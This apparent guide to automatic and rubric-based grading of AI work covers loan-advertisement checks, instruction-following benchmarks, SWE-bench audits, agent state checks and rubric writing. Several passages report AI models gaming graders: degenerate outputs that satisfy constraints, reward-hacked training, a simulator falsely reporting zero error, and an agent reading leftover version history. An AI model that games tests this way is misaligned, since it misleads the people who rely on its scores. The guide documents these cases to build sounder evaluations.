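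The lender's records also have to be current, since § 1026.24 allows an advertisement to state only terms that the lender will offer. In *Understanding Regulation Z's Advertising Requirements*, Consumer Compliance Outlook describes a lender that advertised a discount on home equity credit that it did not offer, partly because of staff turnover and misread procedures. Checking the advertisement's arithmetic would not reveal that the discount was unavailable.

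A check can also go wrong when it extracts the terms from the text. The commentary allows repayment terms in the form "48 monthly payments of $27.83 per $1,000 borrowed". This loan's terms in that form would be 36 payments of $31.80 per $1,000, which `payment_correct` would reject unless the developer had allowed for this wording. A language model may find variously worded terms more reliably than a list of search patterns, and code can still do the calculation, but any misreading by the model then becomes an error in the check.

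Even copying the rule can introduce a mistake. A plain-text copy of the eCFR page can lose the fraction bar in "1/8", which turns the tolerance into 18 percentage points. The program would then accept 9%, and even 0%. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.22* has the fraction intact. Official examples make good tests for such mistakes. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14*, a lender may state an APR of 14.33333% as 14.33%, 14.3% or 14¼%, but not as 14.2% or 14%. That comment concerns revolving credit, but the tolerance is the same eighth of a point, so `apr_correct` should accept the first three values and reject the last two.

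### Whether a reader would notice

Suppose the advertisement is a web page with "9% interest" in large type at the top and "10.39% APR" in pale grey at the bottom, next to the repayment terms. It passes all four checks, but § 1026.24 doesn't allow the interest rate to be more conspicuous than the APR and requires every disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous".

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.17 General disclosure requirements*, that phrase means that the disclosures must be in a "reasonably understandable form". They must be legible, and the layout must not hide how the terms relate to one another. With one exception for mortgages, there is no minimum type size, and § 1026.24 doesn't require the terms to appear in any particular place in an advertisement. A program can read the size, colour and position of each figure from the page's code and flag the grey APR for review. It can't determine whether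 a borrower would see the figure or understand why the page gives two different rates. The lender could find out by showing the page to some likely borrowers and asking them what the loan costs.

Using a minimum type size, such as 12-point, as the test would create a new rule. It would reject a legible advertisement in 11-point type and accept a confusing one in 14-point type.

For home loans, the regulation provides some measurable substitutes. Certain disclosures must have "equal prominence" with the rate or payment that triggered them, and the commentary treats them as equally prominent if they are in the same type size. They must also be in "close proximity", and they qualify if they are immediately beside, above or below the figure with no text or graphics in between. A disclosure that passes one of these tests meets that requirement, but failing the test doesn't prove a violation, so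 the code should return "pass" or "refer to a person" and never "fail".

### IFEval and the nonsense objection

Critics of the instruction-following test IFEval have also pointed out that a text can have a required feature without being good. Zhou, Lu and colleagues created the test at Google, and described it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), to avoid the expense of human graders and the possible bias of model judges. They added one to three instructions to each request, each of which a short program can check. A language model helped them remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and they edited the results by hand.

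Even these checks can reject a correct response. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and a plain string match will fail because of the asterisks that mark bold text. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. The strict score uses the response as written. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of the response, made by removing or keeping the asterisks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. GPT-4 followed every instruction on 76.9 per cent of prompts by the strict score and 79.3 per cent by the loose score. Some of that gain may be undeserved, because a response that breaks its word limit can pass once the program has removed its first line.

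In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection, that a model can write "incoherent nonsense" and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c". This is correct as a description of the code. However, they propose expert rubrics as the alternative and work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

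*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that some models do behave like this. The researchers used IFBench, the newer test of the same kind, and had three language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. One prompt required exactly five numbers in the response. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which earned full credit from the code but a quality rating of 2.00. Its answer to the same request without the constraint was rated 9.33. Among the leading models tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality ratings.

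Some of that loss comes from the constraints themselves rather than from evasion. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced IFBench, gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Any response that obeys is likely to be a poor recipe. But a writer can easily fit five numbers into a proper explanation, so the constraint doesn't excuse DeepSeek's reply.

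The problem gets worse when developers use the checks as a training reward. When Yoon and colleagues trained models this way in five configurations, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They also tried adding a small bonus for responses to which the original model, given the request alone, assigned about the same likelihood as its own earlier answers. With the bonus, the constraint score rose only to 34.6, but quality held at 4.6. The bonus needs an upper limit, because when they rewarded likelihood without one, one model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

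IFEval and IFBench can be defended on the grounds that their checks are sound for the narrow properties they test. Code can check whether a response contains five numbers, and a user whose form accepts 100 words needs a reply of that length as well as a good one. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* calls this skill "precise instruction following" and treats it as important in its own right. That seems right, but it limits what the score can be used for. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation site Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, which treats them as a much broader measure than the code supports.

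Models' ability to follow checkable instructions may be narrower than their IFEval scores suggest. In 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, while much stronger ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 per cent on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* attributes the difference to models overfitting to IFEval's 25 constraint types.

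The natural fix is to keep the code checks and grade the content as well. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks for a document that follows an outline, and it applies most constraints to a single section, so that a paragraph of German elsewhere doesn't satisfy an instruction to write the history section in German. A model judge checks whether each section covers the required content. These criteria carry enough weight that a well-formatted document with no content scores close to zero. However, the judge makes the grading less reliable, since its F1 score against human annotators (a measure that combines precision and recall) was only 0.73. The loan advertisement needs a similar addition, because a page of gibberish that contained "36 monthly payments of $635.99" and "10.39% APR" would pass all four checks. A later section explains how to combine the two kinds of criteria in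 one score.

### Sorting the criteria of a consumer standard

Regulation Z was written for lenders. The *Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets expectations for financial products that use AI. It comes from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for consumers, and has nine principles, each with more detailed criteria. The examples in the table come from three of these principles: *Transparency and Accountability*, *Honesty and Non-Manipulation* and *Duty of Vigor*, which requires a product to help users find and use their rights.

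| What the product should do | What code can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Show each part of a transaction's price, and the total, before asking for approval | Whether the parts match the fee schedule, add up and appear before the request | Whether the user can follow the list |
| Identify the company that supplies its AI model | Whether the name matches the product's records | Very little |
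| State whether an offered rate is above, at or below market | Whether the statement agrees with a dated table of rates | Whether the table suits this borrower |
| Keep to a correct answer when the user objects | Whether a numerical answer stays the same | Whether a written answer has softened |
| Avoid "fabricated urgency" | Whether a stated deadline matches the lender's records | Whether the wording puts unfair pressure on the user |
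| Tell a user whether the reasons for a credit refusal are specific or vague | Whether the product gives an assessment | Whether the assessment is right |
| Use language that is easy for all users to understand | Sentence length and similar proxies | Whether users understand it |

Most rows have entries in both columns, so labeling whole criteria "code" or "not code" would miss checks that a program can do well. For example, a developer can split the criterion on prices so that a reader judges only whether the list is clear and code checks the rest.

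A search for required words can also pass a response that breaks the Standard. When a product makes a financial recommendation, it must give the main basis for the recommendation, its limitations and at least one alternative. Consumer Reports doesn't accept a general disclaimer such as "this is not investment advice" as a substitute, but a program that searched for a disclaimer would pass a response that gave only that.

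### Rules that change, differ by place or leave terms open

A correct check can become wrong when the law changes, even if the code stays the same. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026 and ended lenders' liability under that Act for disparate impact, where a neutral policy produces worse outcomes for a protected group. Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination* notes that this liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and various state laws. The Standard still requires companies to test for such outcomes, using invented customers who have the same finances but differ in a protected characteristic. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, the Consumer Reports article that announced the Standard, gives the weaker federal rule as a reason for having an independent standard.

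A program that compares outcomes for those customers would measure the same gap on 20 July and 22 July. Whether the gap may breach the law now depends on the date, the kind of credit and the state. It's therefore better to keep the measurement separate from the legal verdict, and to store each rule with its citation, its territory and the dates on which it applies:

```
rules = every stored rule where
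    rule.territory includes ad.place
    and rule.start_date <= ad.date
    and (rule.end_date is empty or ad.date < rule.end_date)
```

Keeping the expired versions lets a tester regrade an old advertisement under the law in force when it ran. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated legal criteria among the ways a bank's measures of AI performance can fail. Specialists at the bank BNY rated the probability of this failure as medium and its impact as high. Flanagan and colleagues recommend keeping a watchlist of regulations and having someone update the criteria as the rules change. The watchlist should track individual sections rather than whole titles. In June 2026, the eCFR page for § 1026.22 showed that Title 12, the volume of banking rules that contains it, had been amended the previous day, but the section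 itself had last changed in December 2015.

Open terms such as "reasonable" are harder to encode, although regulators sometimes define them with numbers. Advertisements for variable-rate home loans must use a "reasonably current" index and margin, the two figures that determine the rate. Under the commentary to § 1026.24, these figures qualify if they were in effect within 60 days before a direct mailing, or within 30 days before an advertisement is printed or emailed, so a program can check this by subtracting one date from another.

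Other parts of the regulation give no number. On a home loan, the lender can leave an appraisal fee out of the finance charge if the fee is "bona fide and reasonable in amount". A developer could compare the fee with typical local prices, but those prices would come from the developer, not the regulation, and an unusually high fee is a reason to ask a lawyer. If the $400 in the example were an appraisal fee on a home loan, the APR would be 9% with the fee left out and 10.39% with it included. The program can report both figures, but a person has to decide whether $400 was reasonable.

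## Grading finished work by tests and end states

The checks on the loan advertisement apply to its text. When an AI system has repaired a program or refunded a customer, a grader can also run the program or look for the refund in the database. The system can then choose its own wording and method. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so a bad repair can pass. Some tests also check for requirements that nobody gave the system, which can make a good repair fail.

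### Tests that must start passing and tests that must not break

Suppose a shop's program works out a total by subtracting a coupon from the price. A customer reports that a $15 coupon on a $10 order gives a total of −$5, when it should be zero. The developer who fixes this writes test A, which checks that the same order now comes to $0. Test A fails on the old code and should pass after any proper repair. Test B checks that a $3 coupon on a $10 order gives $7. It passes already and has to keep passing. Here is how four versions of the calculation do:

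| Calculation | Test A | Test B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price - coupon` (unchanged) | Fails | Passes | Rejected |
| `0` | Passes | Fails | Rejected |
| `max(price - coupon, 0)` | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| `0 if coupon == 15 else price - coupon` | Passes | Passes | Accepted |

The last version is a false accept because it fixes the bug only for the coupon in the customer's report. A third test with a $20 coupon would catch it. The tests could also produce a false reject. If the developer had put the new calculation in a function called `floor_at_zero` and the tests called that function by name, the third version would fail with an error even though it is correct.

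SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from, applies this design to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests, which come from the change the project's developers made. Tests like A are called FAIL_TO_PASS, and tests like B are called PASS_TO_PASS.

Those developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and many of the tests don't work for other valid fixes. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the problems, with three people reviewing each. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of the problems. The screeners flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions. In one case, the problem description was a report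 that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The test required a warning that the setting was being withdrawn, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that passed the screening. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on it, compared with 16 per cent on the original set. Average scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

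### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The screening missed many faults. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, only six points higher than six months before, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they found.

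The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests for the program pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned anywhere in the problem, so a working solution without that function failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

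The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. o3 could pass the tests for the other 362, but those tests may still accept bad solutions.

Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. One of them required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When a test requires something a solver could not work out, passing may be evidence only that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for these two reasons and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

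It later withdrew that recommendation. The top score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

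| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Reason for close review | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Problems reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Judged defective | About 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Neither total is complete, because nobody reviewed the remaining problems as closely. The two figures for Pro also show that experienced reviewers can disagree about what counts as broken. However, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 flagged tasks.

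### How wrong work passes

If 27.4 per cent of Pro's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7 per cent of the set. It may have remembered the original fix or guessed an unstated requirement, or the tests may have checked too little. Low test coverage was the main fault in 4.1 per cent of Pro's tasks according to the agents and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers, the largest difference between the two reviews.

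*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two tasks with inadequate tests. One came from a change that had only adjusted existing tests to fit a new type signature, so the benchmark had no new test for the behaviour the task required. In the other, from a project called flipt, the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". A test there checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is "true", but the test expects "false", so it rejects a correct solution and accepts the original mistake. The project later fixed the error, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests.

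The best available estimate of both error rates comes from Datacurve, whose benchmark DeepSWE competes with Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark in May 2026 and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A model judge decided whether each solution worked. Pro's tests had accepted 8.5 per cent of the wrong solutions and rejected 24 per cent of the right ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3 and 1.1 per cent.

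Datacurve sampled tasks at random, which is an advantage over OpenAI's selected problems, but it sampled only 30, and any mistake by the judge counts as a mistake by the tests. The company also had an obvious interest in the result. DeepSWE's main selling point, according to the description of an AI Engineer conference talk by one of the company's engineers, is that its 113 tasks were newly commissioned rather than taken from published code. Still, OpenAI's audit makes high error rates on Pro believable.

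Errors of this size would narrow the gaps between models' scores. If the error rates were the same for all models, a model that really solves 60 per cent of the tasks would score 0.76 × 60 + 0.085 × 40 = 49 per cent, and one that solves 20 per cent would score 0.76 × 20 + 0.085 × 80 = 22 per cent. The stronger model's score would be too low and the weaker one's slightly too high, so a gap of 40 points would shrink to 27.

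Graders for larger programs have the same problem. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 23 tasks that involved either reviving old scientific software or rebuilding an engineering program from its specification. They found 28 faults in their own graders and other test materials, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. These counts aren't error rates, and they may understate the faults that accepted bad work, because people are more likely to investigate when a strong model fails than when it succeeds.

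One of the false accepts came from a pass mark of 90 per cent. The task had 13 circuit designs, so 12 correct ones were enough for full marks, and a program passed even though the grader had proved one of its circuits wrong. The other came from a task to write a simulator of fluid flow, which has to divide space into a grid and calculate the flow step by step. One 134-line program had no grid. It evaluated formulas from the task's specification and reported zero for a measure of its error. It got full marks once Liu and colleagues had renamed one of its outputs, without changing the calculation, because the grader used the program's reported error instead of recalculating it.

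### Checking what an agent changed

An agent can say it has finished when it hasn't, because it may have misread an error message or not noticed that the last step failed. Benchmarks for agents therefore inspect the system the agent was working on. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a browsing benchmark that checks whether an order exists in the shop's records instead of relying on a confirmation page. OSWorld, which gives agents a whole computer to operate, inspects files, application settings and databases after the agent has stopped.

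A tester can write such a check in two ways. The first is to store the complete correct end state and require a match. The second is to list particular facts that must be true. Suppose an agent has to refund $40 for order 118 and close the customer's ticket:

| What the agent did | Complete match | Listed facts (refund is $40, ticket closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success but changed nothing | Rejects | Rejects |
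| Did the job, with the reason "damaged" where the stored state has "arrived damaged" | Rejects (wrongly) | Accepts |
| Did the job and also cancelled the customer's other order | Rejects | Accepts (wrongly) |

ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 customer and staff support tasks, requires the final state to match a stored one. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) notes that a correct decision fails if the agent records it with non-standard values. AutomationBench covers 600 business workflows in 47 simulated applications. It instead checks the final state against fixed assertions and includes misleading records to catch careless agents, according to *ShellBench* (2026). A sensible compromise is to list the required facts, require every other record to stay unchanged, and exempt fields where the wording doesn't matter.

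An end state usually doesn't show how the agent reached it, which Anthropic mostly regards as an advantage. Checks that an agent used certain tools in a certain order tend to be brittle, because agents often find valid methods that the tester didn't expect. But some steps are required whatever the outcome. If an agent issues a refund without confirming the customer's identity, the refund record may still look correct. So Anthropic's example of a refund task requires the agent to call an identity check, as well as process the refund and resolve the ticket.

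Even a check on the outcome can be too narrow. In a flight-booking problem from τ2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic says its solution was better for the user. The stored outcome evidently didn't allow for this solution. Whether the verdict was a false reject depends on what the test was for. A traveller would presumably want the better booking, while an airline might not want its agents to look for loopholes. The tester has to decide the test's purpose before writing the check, and a stored end state can hide a failure to do so.

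State checks also require each attempt to start in a clean environment. If files from an earlier attempt remain, the required result may already be there, or the agent may learn from them. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

### FrontierCode 2.0 and the maintainer's standard

A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real changes to open-source projects, and ran the tests that human developers had written for the same changes. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), METR found in its experiments that models with high benchmark scores often write code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

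FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, and it asks whether a maintainer would merge the change into the project. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each one. They also decided which criteria would block a merge. A solution that fails any of these scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. (A later section compares ways of combining criteria.)

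The grading still starts with hidden tests, but Lu and colleagues add several other checks:

- Code runs any tests that the agent wrote on the original, faulty program, where they must fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.
- Code counts the files and lines changed, to catch an agent that rewrites things it had no reason to touch. A model sometimes checks whether the changes are in the right place.
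- For some tasks, a model edits the hidden tests to fit the names used in the solution before code runs them. This would have saved the pylint solutions, though a careless edit could also remove a genuine failure.
- A model judge reads the changes for readability and good design.

One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so the code would pass a test of its behaviour. The maintainer classed this as a blocking fault because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning.

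Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) came out in October with 43 per cent more blocking criteria. It puts particular weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but a careful developer would infer. For instance, if the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

This is uncomfortably close to what OpenAI counted as a defect in SWE-Bench Pro, where hidden tests enforced requirements missing from the prompt. The difference is whether the solver could have worked out the requirement. OpenAI's investigators made the same distinction when they searched the nearby code for evidence before calling a task underspecified. A solver can find a second bug of the same kind by reading the code, but can't find the name `get_annotation` that way. Many cases will fall between these two, and the best way to decide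 them is to have a competent outsider attempt the task, as Cognition's researchers did for a random subset in the first version.

FrontierCode has the advantage of measuring things that matter to the people who maintain the code. Version 2.0 also separates models better than version 1.1. Eight models scored between 43.9 and 54.6 per cent on version 1.1 and between 17.7 and 45.5 per cent on version 2.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 first on both. The wider spread doesn't prove that the criteria are right, since adding any strict criterion could produce one.

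This approach takes a lot of expert time, and some verdicts now depend on a model judge or on one maintainer's taste. Outsiders can do little to check those verdicts, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Cognition says the first version had 81 per cent fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but in its announcement it uses this figure for false accepts in one place and for all misclassifications in another. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

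In 80 per cent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had merged. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle mistakes in the merged code, including one security vulnerability. Acceptance by a maintainer is therefore an imperfect ground truth, which supports the extensive checking.

### Agents' Last Exam and professional work

Most professions have nothing like a test suite. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to extend automatic grading to them with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. More than 250 experts supplied projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer and saves its files in a folder. A program then compares those files with the expert's reference, which is kept in a separate folder the agent can't see, and returns a score from 0 to 1.

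Depending on the kind of file, the grader may check for exact values, check that figures fall within a tolerance, measure the distance between two 3D surfaces, or compare how a game behaves when the same keys are pressed. Most tasks begin with a condition that must hold before any quality score counts. For example, a program that guides a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would be.

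Sun and colleagues reject any task that can only be graded by asking a model whether the result looks correct. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce a video clip, use a model judge, but it answers narrow yes-or-no questions about visible evidence, and code adds up the answers. This policy is strict by the field's standards, and it makes grading cheap to repeat. Two comparable tests of professional projects, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, rely on human experts for grading.

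The policy also restricts what the exam can measure. It rules out "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing to compare the result with, but allows "Reproduce the game mota.exe" because a program can check the maps and characters against the original. A game studio, however, would usually pay for the first task. The exam can show that an agent can produce a specified result with professional accuracy, but it provides much less evidence about work that consists mostly of deciding what to make.

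Grading the finished files also lets agents avoid the software that professionals use. For 34 per cent of the public tasks, the main tool is a program with a graphical interface, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead. The client may not care if the file is right, but a pass isn't evidence that the agent can operate the software.

In June 2026 the best configuration, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, fully passed 24 per cent of the public tasks. On the hardest group of 38 tasks it passed none but averaged 11.2 per cent, so it got some of them partly right. Stronger models have come out since.

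### Testing the tests

A tester can find many of these faults before any AI system takes the test, by giving the grader work whose correct verdict is already known:

1. Grade the starting point with nothing done. It must fail. Liu and colleagues did this for every task.
2. Grade a reference solution. It must pass, which shows that the task is solvable and the grader is set up properly.
3. Grade a second correct solution that works differently. It must pass too.
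4. Grade solutions that are deliberately wrong or incomplete. They must all fail.
5. Solve the task by the method that the instructions prescribe, and measure how close the result comes to the required threshold.

Step 2 isn't enough alone, because the original fix in SWE-bench passes its own tests by design, including the tests that rejected so many other correct solutions. Step 3 would have caught the import of `get_annotation`. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had each task's author do steps 3 and 4, playing a "lazy or adversarial programmer" for the wrong solutions. They also asked Devin for new ways to cheat. Because FrontierCode awards partial scores, each author also had to write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them.

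Step 5 is less familiar. Suppose an agent must estimate the area under y = x² between 0 and 1 by dividing it into ten strips with straight tops. That method gives 0.335, which is 0.5 per cent above the exact area of one third. If the grader accepts only answers within 0.1 per cent of the exact area, every agent that follows the instructions will fail. The reference solution wouldn't reveal the problem if its author had used the exact formula. When Liu and colleagues first ran such a probe, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet, and they deleted one test case.

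Even a reachable threshold can be wrong if it doesn't match the task's instructions. Several METR tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic points out that this penalised models that followed the instructions. A solution that scored exactly the threshold would have exposed the mismatch.

Trial runs by AI agents can provide some of the same evidence. Several agents attempted each task in *JobBench* (2026), a test of professional work, and more than 95 per cent of the criteria were met by at least one agent. Most of the criteria are therefore probably achievable separately, but one piece of work might not be able to meet them all. If a strong model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model.

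Agreement between models is another reason to investigate, but it shouldn't decide the verdict. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scaling factor that the specification never defined. In another case, four models agreed with one another, but the reference was right. The program that generated the test data had repaired a faulty shape before measuring its area, and the grader had not.

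When the expected answers come from the reference solution, as with RuleArena's tax questions, mistakes in that solution can go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues found one such error only because three models' logs differed from the reference in the same way, and they recommend working out a few expected results by hand. The two false accepts in their suite need different fixes. If a single failure proves the work wrong, the pass mark has to be 100 per cent. When a program reports a figure about its own output, the grader should recalculate that figure from the output.

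If a repair changes only the grader, Liu and colleagues regrade the existing work. If it adds information to the instructions, they run the agents again, because the agents had originally attempted a different task.

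## Writing a rubric and having experts review it

Suppose a borrower asks an AI system, "A lender is offering me $20,000 over 36 months at 9%, with a $400 fee upfront. My credit union charges 10% with no fee. Which should I take?" The grader has no program to run or database to inspect, and good replies can differ in almost every word, so someone has to write down what a good reply contains.

The lender's loan, from the advertising example, has an APR of 10.39%. The credit union's loan has an APR of 10%, so it is slightly cheaper. Over three years it costs $3,232 in interest, while the lender's costs $3,296 in interest and fees. A reply that compares only the interest rates picks the wrong loan.

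### Choosing experts and stating the user's need

Writing criteria is a different skill from practising a profession, so some projects test for it. *The AI Productivity Index* (Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor, a company that sells expert data, chose 137 bankers, consultants, lawyers and physicians. Mercor interviewed each candidate for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics.

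People called "experts" vary widely in how specialized they are. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, used the word for people with a strong scientific or technical background who were good at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists. That level of knowledge is probably enough for a question about two loans, but a rubric on drug doses needs a clinician.

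Before drafting criteria, the expert should write down what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based only on the wording of the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The rubric writers for ComplexConstraints, Surge AI's instruction-following benchmark, therefore read several model responses and restated the user's aim in their own words before writing any criteria. For the loan question, the restatement might be "The user wants the cheaper loan and doesn't know how to weigh the fee against the rate."

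By contrast, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, showed their annotators only the request. They worried that criteria written after reading the responses can describe whichever response the annotator liked. An expert can avoid most of this risk by drafting the rubric from the request before reading any responses. Zhang and colleagues also checked some finished rubrics against responses that the annotators hadn't seen.

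The expert then writes a reference response. Writing it may reveal that the request lacks necessary information, and the expert can test the criteria on the finished response. But the response is only one good answer. If it compares the loans by APR, a criterion copied from it would fail a reply that correctly compares total costs, much as SWE-bench's tests failed repairs that differed from the original.

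### Turning a vague criterion into a gradable one

A first draft might say, "Compares the cost of the loans clearly and accurately." Two graders could disagree about "clearly", and neither has a figure to check "accurately" against. Both faults appear in a list of eight compiled by Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, most of whom work for Snorkel AI, another seller of expert data. They suggest giving a vague term an anchor, such as a checklist, a threshold, an example or a decision rule. Here is a version that a grader can apply:

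> The response states that the credit union's loan costs less once the $400 fee is included, and supports this with either the APRs (10% against 10.26% to 10.51%) or the total costs ($3,232 against $3,296, each within $5).

The grader no longer has to work out the answer, and a reply can use either method. Benchek and colleagues' rubrics also include answers. One criterion in a banking task gives a fund manager's share of the profit as $16.671 million and accepts anything from $16.505 million to $16.838 million.

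The new version no longer covers clarity. The expert could add "Explains what an APR is if it uses the term", which is gradable but covers only a small part of what makes an explanation clear.

Some requirements don't appear in the request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research on everyday and work questions, labels each criterion as stated or only implied by the user, and as objective or subjective to judge. The labels help a reviewer find the criteria most likely to need discussion.

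### How small a criterion should be

Rubric writers are usually advised to put one requirement in each criterion. If a single criterion requires the APR, total cost and monthly payment of two loans, a reply with five of the six figures earns no credit unless the grader invents a rule for partial credit.

Experts can also take this too far. Suppose the rubric consists of these six criteria, with equal weights:

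1. States the lender's monthly payment ($635.99).
2. States the credit union's monthly payment ($645.34).
3. Mentions the $400 fee.
4. Compares the two interest rates.
5. Recommends one of the loans.
6. Identifies the credit union's loan as the cheaper one.

Suppose a system replies, "Take the lender's loan. Its 9% rate beats 10%, so you'll pay $635.99 a month instead of $645.34, and the fee is only $400." This reply meets the first five criteria and scores 83 per cent, although its advice is wrong. The parts it gets right are of little use to the user without a sound comparison, and it would get no credit under the longer criterion above.

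Mehta and colleagues call their rule "maximum viable atomicity", meaning that a criterion should be the smallest unit that is still meaningful. They warn that over-split criteria used as a training reward can push a model towards answers that are confidently wrong, and the loan example shows how easily this can happen. They haven't measured the rule's effect separately from that of their other design choices. A useful test for a criterion is whether a reply that met only that criterion would help the user at all. A criterion about the monthly payments passes because the borrower has to budget for them, but one about mentioning the fee fails because the borrower already knows about it.

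More criteria don't necessarily make a better rubric. Benchek and colleagues cut their criteria from an average of 29 per task to 15, partly by deleting surplus ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has exactly 30 criteria for every case. Authors who have to reach a fixed number must be tempted to split or pad the criteria for simple cases.

### Weights and penalties

A rubric for the loan question might look like this:

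| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the credit union's loan costs less after including the fee, with APRs or total costs | +5 |
| Gives both monthly payments, each within $1 | +2 |
| Points out that repaying early would widen the gap between the loans | +1 |
| Invents a term of either loan, such as a charge for early repayment | −4 |

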